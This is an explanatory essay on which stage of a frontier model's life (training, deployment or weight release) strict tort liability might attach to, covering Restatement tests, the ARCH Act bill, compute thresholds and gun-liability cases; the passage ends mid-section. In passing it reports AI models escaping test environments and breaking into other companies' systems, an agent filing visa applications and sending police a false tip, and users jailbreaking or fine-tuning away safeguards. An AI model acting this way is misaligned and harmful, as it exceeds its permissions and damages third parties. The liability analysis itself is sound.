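# What counts as the dangerous activity under strict liability for AI: training, deployment or release of model weights

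## How strict liability attaches to an activity, and the stages of a frontier model's life

Under strict liability, a person who causes harm is liable for it without proof that they were careless. It belongs to tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever injured them. In the United States, courts apply it to a short list of unusually dangerous activities, and blasting with explosives is the standard example. Some scholars, campaigners and legislators want to add frontier AI to that list. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, would then pay for the harm its model causes even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

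Strict liability attaches to an activity, so someone has to define that activity. A developer trains a model on rented computers, uses it inside the company, sells access to it and may publish it for anyone to download. Other people then modify and use it. Any of these steps could be the covered activity, meaning the conduct that makes a person strictly liable under a given rule, and the choice affects who has to pay for harm.

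### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who favours strict liability for advanced AI, explains it with a road accident in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. If a driver runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large SUV or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil similarly expects judges and juries in AI cases to look at how a developer trained and deployed a system, and probably not at whether anyone should have trained and deployed it at all.

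Negligence is, for now, the main liability rule that frontier developers face. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that defends negligence as the basis for AI liability, calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them. Negligence covers every activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others, so a plaintiff need not show that the defendant's conduct belongs to a special category.

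Products liability makes sellers and distributors pay for harm caused by defective products. Under a typical statute, the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 14, Chapter 10. Liability*, a business that sells goods in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition is liable for the physical harm they cause, even if it took all possible care. This applies only if the goods were expected to reach the user without significant change and did so. If a soda bottle bursts in a customer's hand because of a flaw in the glass, the customer has to show the flaw but need not show that the bottler was careless. The label "strict" is somewhat imprecise, since *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes the field as a mix of standards, some of them close to negligence. It is also unsettled whether software is a product.

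A defendant can be strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity without having been careless or having made a defective product. Between October 2004 and August 2005, a contractor set off more than a hundred blasts near the Dyer family's house in Prospect, Maine, the closest about 100 feet away. The basement floor sank by as much as three inches and cracked. Six blasts slightly exceeded the federal guideline for vibration, but the family's expert testified that even blasting within the guideline could damage the house if it stood on loose fill. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), the first case in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, Maine's highest court abandoned its rule that homeowners like the Dyers must prove negligence. It sent the case back to determine whether this blasting was abnormally dangerous and whether it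 had caused the damage. If both were true, the contractor's care would be no defence.

*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that strict liability gives people a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, because they pay for all the harm it causes. Under negligence, they pay only for harm caused by carelessness, so they can take proper care and then do as much of the activity as they like. The definition of the activity therefore matters much more under strict liability, because it determines whether a developer has a reason to cut back on training or on publishing weights.

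### The two Restatement tests

Most discussion of what counts as abnormally dangerous starts from the Restatements of Torts, which are sets of rules distilled from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, drafts and publishes them. It writes them mainly for courts, in the language a judge would use to announce the law rather than as statutory commands (American Law Institute, 2025). Restatements are commentary and are not binding by themselves, but many courts find them highly persuasive, according to a research guide from Brooklyn Law School.

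Under section 519 of the Second Restatement (1977), one who "carries on an abnormally dangerous activity" is liable for the resulting harm to other people, their land or their chattels (movable property), "although he has exercised the utmost care". This liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite knocks down a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian must prove negligence.

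Section 520 gives six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies:

- (a) the "existence of a high degree of risk of some harm" to other people, their land or their chattels;
- (b) the "likelihood that the harm that results from it will be great";
- (c) the "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care";
- (d) the "extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage";
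- (e) the "inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on";
- (f) how far the activity's dangers outweigh its "value to the community".

The judge, not the jury, weighs these six factors. According to the drafters' comment, one factor alone may not be enough and several are ordinarily needed, but a plaintiff can win without all six if those present weigh heavily.

The Third Restatement, published in 2010, replaces the weighing of six factors with two required conditions. Under section 20, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's course outline *Strict Liability*, the activity must first create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm", and must do so "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Second, it must be "not one of common usage". Place and social value are no longer separate factors, and common usage, previously one of the six,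 is now an absolute bar. Because the test refers to "all actors", the judge has to imagine everyone involved being careful, not just the defendant, so a danger that careful customers would remove does not seem to count.

Common usage is hard to define. Driving is the standard example because a large fraction of the community does it, so it stays under negligence regardless of how many deaths it causes. But Shavell points out that an activity carried on by a single company can also count as common if its results are widespread, as with a town's gas pipes or electric wires. Courts have held pesticide spraying common in some cases and uncommon in others. Shavell would abolish the condition, and found no other country that limits strict liability in this way.

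Courts can and do depart from either test. In 2009 the Maine court counted at least forty-one states with some form of strict liability for blasting. Most of them had adopted neither the First nor the Second Restatement's test and instead held blasters liable for whatever damage they caused. New Hampshire still required proof of negligence, and Massachusetts applied strict liability to flying debris and negligence to vibration.

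In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), thieves had blown up a storage magazine holding about 80,000 pounds of explosives outside Anchorage, apparently to hide an earlier theft, and damaged buildings more than two miles away. The Supreme Court of Alaska thought the companies that ran the magazine would probably be strictly liable under the six factors in section 520. But it declined to apply those factors to explosives, because weighing the degree of risk and the suitability of the site seemed too much like a negligence inquiry. It instead held the companies liable under the older rule, which imposed strict liability without weighing the factors.

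A court hearing an AI case could therefore use the Second Restatement's test, the Third's or neither, and a legislature could instead name the activity in a statute. Without a statute, plaintiffs would struggle to establish strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they usually decline to hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once it has left the maker's control.

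The Anchorage companies were strictly liable for storing explosives, even though they had not set them off. The Restatements likewise refer to the manufacture, storage, transportation and use of explosives, so dynamite also passes through stages, and a person can be liable for one without having taken part in the others. Unlike a stick of dynamite, a model can be on its developer's servers, on a university's computers and in a thief's possession at the same time, and switching off one copy does not affect the others.

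### From training run to running agent

Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer, D, trains a model, M, on computers owned by a cloud provider, P. D uses M internally and then sells access to it. A thief, T, copies the weights while they are still secret, and D later publishes them. A university, U, fine-tunes M (trains it further on new data) to diagnose rare diseases, and a company, C, runs M as an agent that carries out tasks on its own.

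| Stage | What happens to M | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | D builds M from raw data | D, on P's machines | D; P, by shutting off the machines |
| Post-training | D adds skills and safeguards | D, on P's machines | D; P, as before |
| Internal deployment | D's staff put M to work | D | D |
| Public deployment | D sells access | D | D, for one customer or for all |
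| Theft | T copies the weights | D and T | D for its own copy; T for the stolen one |
| Open-weight release | D publishes the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Each holder, for that holder's copy only |
| Modification | U fine-tunes M | U, or D if U works through D's interface | U; also D if U works through D's interface |
| Operation as an agent | C gives M tools and a task | C, or D if C buys access | C; also D if C buys access |

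Ramakrishnan describes most of this sequence in detail. In pre-training, the weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm shows the model the beginning of a passage, compares its prediction of the next piece of text with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this until the predictions are reliable. The resulting model can only continue a text. Pre-training takes an enormous amount of computing, and a few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, dominate the supply. So from the start, M's weights may sit on hardware owned by P rather than D.

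M becomes useful during post-training. D's staff fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process strengthens whatever led to high-scoring ones. Ramakrishnan attributes most of the recent gains in coding and mathematics to a form of reinforcement learning that uses problems with checkable answers. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse some requests, such as those for advice on making weapons. A definition of "training" that covered only pre-training would therefore leave out the stage at which M acquires many of its dangerous skills, and its safeguards. Even a broad definition would leave out some dangerous skills, because D can also raise M's abilities without further training, by surrounding it with other software (called scaffolding) or by giving it more computing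 time per question.

Internal deployment means D's use of M inside the company, before or without any release. Developers use their models this way mostly to speed up AI research, but also to test and monitor other models. Ramakrishnan thinks developers might one day also have their models trade on financial markets. D has the most control over M at this stage because there are no customers or outside copies, but D can only stop what it notices. Ramakrishnan recounts that in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database.

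In public deployment, outsiders send requests to M and receive answers through an app or a programming interface, without access to the weights. D can monitor for suspicious patterns of use, ask for proof of age or profession, correct M's behaviour and cut off users. Ramakrishnan considers these protections substantial but "decidedly imperfect". D may also choose an intermediate arrangement, such as opening M first to operators of critical infrastructure or giving the weights to a few trusted researchers. If researchers receive the weights, a second party holds M even though D has published nothing.

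When D releases M's weights openly, it permanently gives up all of that control. Anyone with modest technical skill can download M and fine-tune away its safeguards, and no one has yet found a reliable way to make safeguards survive this. If D later discovers a flaw, it can post a corrected version but cannot change the copies already downloaded. Theft of the weights has the same effect on a smaller scale, without D's consent.

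A modifier such as U makes a modified copy of M and leaves the original unchanged. If U does this through D's programming interface, the new version stays on D's systems and D can withdraw it. If U works from downloaded weights, D has no control over the new version, and neither does P unless U rents P's machines. Small amounts of fine-tuning or scaffolding can improve performance considerably, so D's tests before release may not reveal everything M will be able to do once others have adapted it.

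To run M as an agent, C connects it to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal and lets it work through a task of many steps. C is the deployer, the firm that uses the model for its own purposes or for its customers. C chooses the task, decides which accounts and systems M can reach, and can stop M if it is monitoring what M does.

### Which of them is carrying on the dangerous activity?

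Suppose C is running U's version of M, and the agent shuts down a hospital's computers and patients die. D trained and published the model, P supplied the machines, U altered the model and C ran it. The harm might not have happened if any one of them had not acted. T had no part in it, but the stolen copy could cause the same harm. In negligence, the court can assess each defendant's care separately. Under strict liability, it must first decide who "carries on" the activity, which depends on what the activity is.

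In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, asked Weil about a similar chain in which one company trains a large model, a second fine-tunes it and a third deploys it. Weil thought the victim could potentially sue all three. Under the regime he prefers, which treats training and deploying such models as abnormally dangerous, a judge would have to decide which step was the dangerous activity and which actors carried it out. Those actors would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only for negligence. He added that in most states a victim can collect the whole judgment from any one of the liable parties, which must then recover the others' shares. A company found to have carried out the dangerous activity could therefore have to pay the full amount at first.

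The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants legislators to define the activity in advance. Its model state bill, the ARCH Act, defines it as the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model. Without such a statute, judges must define the activity themselves, and a judge who describes it broadly, for instance as "developing software", will find it much harder to conclude that the activity is uncommon. The Restatements give judges little help, because both tests begin with "the activity" without defining where it starts and stops.

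## Training as the covered activity

Strict liability could attach as early as training. The developer would then be liable for harm the model does later, no matter who is running it. Gabriel Weil comes close to this position in his Noema essay, where he says courts should treat "creating powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand" as abnormally dangerous, like blasting or keeping a pet tiger.

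Elsewhere he usually names training and deployment together. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that "training and deploying" frontier systems is a problem because developers do not bear the risks this creates for other people. He uses the same pair in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, where he says existing doctrine points towards strict liability but expects judges to find it weird to call any kind of software development abnormally dangerous.

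Some of his proposals depend only on deployment. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, and a developer that could not get it would be unable to deploy. He also told Filan that if a company saw a one-in-a-million chance that deploying a system would cause human extinction, it should wait, perhaps six months, for better tools. Pairing training with deployment matters when a company trains a model and never deploys it, or when somebody else deploys it, but not when the same company trains the model and sells access to it.

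### Why start at training

M acquires most of its abilities in training, and every later copy has them. T's stolen copy, the copies on strangers' computers and U's diagnostic version all come from D's work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) similarly states in its findings that every catastrophic harm a model causes results from decisions by the people who "designed, trained, and released it".

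A training rule also gives victims a defendant they can find. Millions of people and firms use frontier models, but only a handful of companies can afford to train one. According to the bill's findings, developers use contracts to push liability onto businesses that have little ability to test the underlying model or make it safer. If the law holds the trainer liable and voids any contract that makes others reimburse it, as the bill does, the cost stays with the company that made the model.

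D's liability would then not depend on how the harm came about. In the hospital case, the victims would not need to show whether C's instructions or U's fine-tuning caused the agent's behavior. If T's stolen copy had caused the harm, D would still owe them compensation, whereas under a rule that covered only selling access, D could argue that it never sold access to T. Victims would still have to prove that the model was M or a descendant of M, which can be difficult when nobody has logs of its use.

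Changing plans also costs D least before the training run, when it can still make the model smaller or postpone or cancel the run. Afterwards, D has spent the money and has a strong commercial reason to use M. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that developers are best placed to find precautions, such as changing a system's basic architecture and investing more in alignment research, the study of how to make models do what people intend. Developers would have to take many of those precautions before or during training.

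This breadth makes D liable for some events it cannot control. Weil accepts, for instance, that AI companies may be unable to keep a foreign state's hackers out. C would be liable only if it was negligent, even when it chose to connect a model to a hospital's computers.

### What the ARCH Act declares dangerous

The bill's designation clause, section 5(a), covers the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model by a frontier developer. The bill defines both terms.

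Under the bill, a frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition of a frontier model does not mention computing power.

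The bill defines a frontier AI developer as a person that has "conducted or directed a training run" using more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computing power and that "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. The figure is in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. Companies that manage a frontier developer day to day, or share its management, also count as developers, but passive investors and lenders do not. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability by putting its training runs in a subsidiary.

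Read literally, the "and" in the designation clause requires one company to do all three things, so if one company trains a model and an unrelated company releases it, the clause would cover neither. A model that D keeps for its own use would also fall outside the clause until D released it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, gives this reading some support, since it is aimed at those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems.

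The rest of the bill makes it more sensible to read section 5(a) as requiring only one of the three steps for a claim. Section 5(b), which creates the liability, makes a frontier developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, and does not mention release. Section 5(c) extends that liability to every frontier developer in the model's "chain of development", which includes those who contributed by designing, training, fine-tuning, modifying "or" releasing it. A defendant could argue that drafters who wrote "or" in section 5(c) must have meant "and" in section 5(a). But then a company that only trained the model would be in the chain and jointly liable for an activity it had not carried on. A legislature could settle the point by changing "and" to "or" in section 5(a).

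The designation clause may also have effects outside the Act. It declares the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law" and sets no minimum amount of harm, and the bill preserves common-law claims. The family of someone who died in an accident with ten victims could therefore cite the clause in an ordinary tort suit. The Institute's summary suggests that the drafters did not intend this, because it calls frontier development ultra-hazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm. That condition fits the doctrine badly, because judges classify an activity by its risk and treat blasting, for example, as abnormally dangerous even when it injures no one.

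### Measuring a training run

A compute threshold is a line drawn at a given number of FLOP. Its attraction is that a developer can estimate the number before a run starts, whereas nobody can fully test a model's abilities until it exists. The usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token.

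Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. It has 405 billion parameters, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the ARCH Act's threshold. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would come to 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the threshold. If the developer cut the data by about 2%, to 16.6 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold.

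The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, which in some designs are a small fraction of the total. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 32 billion for each token needs only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15.5 trillion tokens.

Legislators already use training-compute thresholds to decide which developers owe safety duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵, but none of the three imposes strict liability.

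| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the provider can contest the classification | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model above 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Published safety framework, incident reports |
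| ARCH Act | Developer has done a run above [10²⁶] | Developer also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model | Strict liability for catastrophic harm |

Llama 3.1's largest version is above the European threshold and below the American ones. The European threshold is also less rigid, because crossing it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing that risk.

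The rules differ on which compute counts toward the threshold. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. The ARCH Act refers to "a training run using aggregate computational resources", which leaves it unclear whether separate runs are added together. If D spends 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, D is above the threshold only if a court adds the two.

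California's definition of a frontier developer also includes a company that has begun training a model and intends to exceed the compute threshold, but the ARCH Act's definition requires a training run that has already exceeded it. A newcomer whose first large model did catastrophic damage halfway through training, before exceeding the threshold, would not be a frontier developer under the ARCH Act.

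### What the threshold misses

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's capability with a small fraction of the compute, so a compute threshold applied to each model separately would often not cover the new model.

The ARCH Act mostly avoids this problem by applying the FLOP test to the developer. If D has passed the test with M and then distils M into a small model, D is strictly liable for the small model too, as long as it is capable of catastrophic harm. If a start-up that has never done a large run distils M instead, the start-up is not liable under the Act, but D may be, because the chain of development includes the maker of any base model from which someone distilled the harmful one. Under the text, D's liability does not depend on whether it agreed to the distillation. D avoids liability only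 if its contribution was too remote for a reasonable judge or jury to treat it as a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. The Institute's summary instead says that the covered models themselves took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would leave out D's small model.

Small models can also cause problems. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that an Anthropic agent tried to fill in State Department visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic described the agent as a "non-frontier research agent". Neither act had much effect or came close to meeting the ARCH Act's definition of catastrophe. But a threshold based on model size could exclude an agent like this even if it did far more damage.

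A training threshold also does not count the computing a developer uses to run the model. Models can often solve harder problems if they produce more intermediate reasoning. Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 1 trillion parameters that writes 10 million tokens on one problem uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one five-millionth of the ARCH Act's threshold.

Better training methods also weaken the compute threshold. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. The largest developers would probably stay above the threshold, because they keep making their training runs bigger. But companies a few years behind them would be able to train models as capable as those that worry legislators now without reaching it. Cheaper chips, by contrast, bring more companies over the threshold,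 but the ARCH Act would exclude companies whose models cannot cause catastrophic harm.

### The objection that training injures nobody

Training can be the covered activity even though a model cannot hurt anyone until someone runs it. The covered activity can be an earlier step than the one that causes the injury, as storage was for the Anchorage companies. Strict liability still requires an injury, so if D trains M, locks it away and nothing happens, D owes nothing.

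Models also act during training. In reinforcement learning they attempt tasks, sometimes with a computer terminal or other tools, and an attempt could damage somebody else's systems. Testing carries a similar risk. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The objection is stronger when the harm happens after M has left D's control. The owner of a dynamite factory is strictly liable to the neighbours if the factory blows up, but once the owner has sold the dynamite, strict liability usually falls on the blaster instead. By analogy, a training rule would cover what M does while D is making it, and perhaps while D keeps it, but not what M does after that.

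A court that wanted to go further would need a reason to treat models differently from dynamite. One possible reason is that a model can do harmful things that its user neither wanted nor foresaw. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that relies on roughly this difference. As Weil describes it, the developer is liable when a system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, and neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended that or could reasonably have foreseen it. This reasoning justifies holding D liable when an agent steals without being told to. It is a much weaker justification when a terrorist asks M for help with a weapon and M complies. In that case, the advocate of a training rule has to argue instead that D created the capability and is easier to find and sue than the terrorist.

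### Can negligence reach the decision to build?

One argument for a training rule is that negligence does not fully cover training. Weil doubts that courts will ask whether a developer should have built a system at all. His July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, makes the stronger claim that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on failures from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil argued again in October that existing law is inadequate, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

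Economists distinguish how carefully people do something (the care level) from how much of it they do (the activity level). Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing the longer route.

Ramakrishnan denies that the decision to build a dangerous model escapes negligence in the same way. The decision can equally be described as too much AI development or as careless AI development, and he finds the second description more natural. He also cites courts that have treated the decision to go ahead at all as a possible breach of duty. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company violates its duty of care by marketing a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone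 to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

He argues that judges protect the truck driver because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but that it has no similar custom of accepting the release of AI systems that might behave dangerously in ways nobody can prevent. He thinks a developer whose defence was that it could not have reduced the risk would invite punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

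These authorities show that a court may condemn the decision to go ahead, but they are weaker evidence that courts will do so with AI. Weil said in the podcast interview that the inquiry is narrow in practice but that this limit appears nowhere in the formal doctrine, so a precedent that permits the broader question does not contradict him. The cricket club won its case because the risk was so small. A frontier model that is useful to millions of people is also hard to compare to a drug that nobody should take. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss such claims without sending them to a jury, citing a Third Restatement comment that discusses dismissal when a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent.

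His examples also concern release more than creation. The drug company was selling its drug, and the chatbot was already in public use. Ramakrishnan applies his argument to the decision to "develop or release" a model, but a jury would find it much easier to say that D should not have released M than that D should not have trained it. If that is right, negligence law leaves its widest gap at training, which supports making training the covered activity.

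What the victim has to prove depends on which act counts as the breach. If the developer's fault was testing too little, the victim must show that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody fully understands the system. Weil gives this difficulty as one reason for strict liability, and Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the burden of proof in comparable cases. If the developer's fault was building the model at all, the difficulty mostly disappears, because the injury would not have happened without the model.

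If courts ask whether a developer should have trained a model and decide that training it was reasonable, the developer pays nothing under negligence, however much harm the model causes, but pays for all of the harm under strict liability. Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason to prefer negligence, because AI brings benefits to society that developers cannot charge for, and a company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may train too little. Weil would address those benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm.

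## Public deployment as the covered activity

A deployment rule applies later than a training rule, starting when D opens M to outsiders. Until then, M can reach only D's staff and whatever systems D has connected it to. After that, anyone with an account can give M a task, and the results can hurt people who have no dealings with D.

D also starts earning money from customers at this point. Ramakrishnan quotes *Powell v. Fall*, an 1880 English case in which the judge thought the owner of a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it causes out of the profits, and should not run it if the profits were too small. A developer that charges for access can build the expected cost of harm into its prices, or close a service that does not earn enough to cover it.

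D can also limit deployment more easily than training. After testing M, D can admit a few hundred customers before admitting a million, leave out a feature, or sell M to hospitals but not to consumers. Under a deployment rule, D could train M, study it for six months and shelve it without ever carrying on the covered activity. If M did damage during those six months, the victims would have to prove negligence.

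### What a developer can do while it hosts the model

The main argument for a deployment rule is that D still controls M. Suppose D worries that M may encourage suicidal users to kill themselves, a risk Ramakrishnan uses as an example. Whether D plans to host M or publish its weights, it can measure how often M does this before launch and train it to do so less. But safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, and some flaws appear only in use. D can't see the conversations if it has published the weights, but if it hosts M, it can detect the dangerous ones, direct those users to a mental health service, retrain M and move every customer to the new version.

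Hosting also lets D decide who gets which abilities. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some topics to a weaker model. OpenAI lets users verify their identity to get access for high-risk cybersecurity work. D can also look for customers who try to bypass M's safeguards through prompts (jailbreaking) or remove them by fine-tuning M through the interface, and can suspend their accounts. Someone with a downloaded copy can jailbreak or fine-tune it in private.

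These controls are far from reliable. Ramakrishnan quotes a December 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 an attempt by state-backed hackers to break into US government systems with Claude's help. But a developer that has to pay for the harm its controls fail to prevent has a reason to improve them, and it can do so while it hosts the model.

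Hosting can also help victims prove their case. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. If the criminal used M through D's interface, D's logs may show which requests came from which account, and a court could order D to produce them. But liability might tempt D to keep fewer logs. Ramakrishnan expects tort liability in general to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, so a deployment statute would probably need to require record-keeping.

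### The gun cases

The chief obstacle in court is that US judges have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Shooting victims have repeatedly sued gun makers under the doctrine and lost.

In 1982, an inmate escaping from an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett with a miniature .22 handgun, permanently injuring him. Burkett sued two manufacturers. A federal court dismissed his negligence and products liability claims, then asked the Oregon Supreme Court whether making and selling such a gun was an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985), the court said it was not. The judges saw danger only in what people did with the gun after the sale, and Burkett had not claimed that making and marketing it was dangerous apart from that. They wrote that a claim that *using* such a gun was abnormally dangerous would "perhaps"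 have fitted Oregon law. Oregon courts had already imposed strict liability for burning fields, spraying herbicide from the air, storing natural gas and blasting.

In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corporation* (1985), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Louisiana law to two lawsuits against gun manufacturers. In one, a man had opened fire in a crowded bar and paralysed Joseph Perkins from the waist down. In the other, a kidnapper had robbed, raped and killed Kathy Newman, and her mother sued the maker of his gun. The trial judge had allowed the mother's claim that selling handguns to the public was ultrahazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous, but the appeals court ruled for the manufacturers in both cases.

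The Fifth Circuit found that Louisiana courts had imposed this kind of liability only for activities connected with land or buildings. The defendant also had to be directly engaged in the activity that caused the injury, and the activity had to be capable of causing injury without anyone else's misconduct. Selling handguns met none of these conditions. In a footnote, the judges added that the manufacturers would have won under the Second Restatement too, because the risk came from using guns, not marketing them. Likewise, storing explosives was abnormally dangerous, but the judges knew of no case in which a court had said the same about selling them.

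Tanya Copier's ex-husband shot her in 1991 with a Smith & Wesson .38, leaving her paraplegic, and she later died of her injuries. Her lawsuit sought damages from the manufacturer on the ground that some handguns were statistically certain to injure or kill people. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, applying Utah law, rejected the claim in *Copier v. Smith & Wesson Corp* (1998). The judges thought that none of the six factors in section 520 applied to making handguns, as opposed to misusing them. They also pointed out that alcohol is statistically certain to kill thousands of people a year, and that Utah's highest court had refused to hold alcohol providers strictly liable.

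The Third Restatement takes the same position. Comment g to section 20, which Ramakrishnan quotes, states that it is "not the sale of guns itself that is dangerous" but "their improper use".

Of the three decisions, only Oregon's comes from a state's highest court. The other two are federal judges' predictions of state law, and the Louisiana one depends heavily on that state's civil code. All three concern the same product, and the Fifth Circuit was openly reluctant to bring about a handgun ban that legislators had not passed. Still, the decisions agree on the main point, and a developer would cite them if sued for offering a model to the public.

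### What "all actors" leaves out

The "all actors" condition in section 20 excludes most misuse. Suppose M contributes to 1,000 serious injuries in a year while D is hosting it. In 900 of them, the user wanted to hurt someone. In 80, a careless customer gave M access to systems it should not have had. In the other 20, D and its customers were all careful, but M did something dangerous that nobody had asked for. A judge applying section 20 would disregard the first 980 and decide whether the risk of injuries like the last 20 is "highly significant".

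Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks advanced models satisfy this part of the test. He argues that their guardrails are bound to be imperfect because the models are complex and unpredictable and people can type anything into them. But he concludes only that nobody can fully remove "some degree of risk to digital infrastructure." Section 20 requires more than some degree of risk, so an advocate would also need evidence of how often careful use goes wrong and how badly.

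The Second Restatement is less explicit, since its factor (c) refers to risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate but does not specify whose care. A court could still read the same limit into it. Louisiana's highest court read that limit into its own state's law in *Kent v. Gulf States Utilities* (1982), on which the Fifth Circuit relied. The Louisiana court held that an electric utility was not strictly liable for injuries from its power lines, because such injuries almost always involve a mistake by the utility, the victim or someone else.

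Assuming that everyone behaves well is unrealistic for a service open to the public. A deployer with millions of customers may not know which of them are criminals, but it can be sure that some are. The usual justification for the assumption is that the criminal is already liable, so the victim has someone to sue. That is little help if the criminal is anonymous or has no money.

D might still be strictly liable for some harms that involve a criminal, because the judge applies the "all actors" condition when classifying the activity. The Anchorage companies were strictly liable for an explosion that thieves had set off, because storing explosives was already on the list of dangerous activities. If hosting M qualified because of the 20 accidents, a victim of one of the 900 deliberate attacks could cite that case. D would reply that strict liability covers only the kind of harm that made the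 activity abnormally dangerous. In Anchorage, the danger was an explosion whether or not thieves were involved. It is less clear that a cyberattack M launches on a criminal's orders is the same kind of harm as one it launches unprompted.

### Is hosting a model selling it or operating it?

The manufacturers in the gun cases had all parted with the gun before the shooting, but D still has M. A customer's request goes to a data centre, where chips that D owns or rents use M's weights to produce the answer. Van der Merwe and colleagues say manufacturers are usually protected once a dangerous object has left their "control and possession", but a hosted model remains in D's control and possession.

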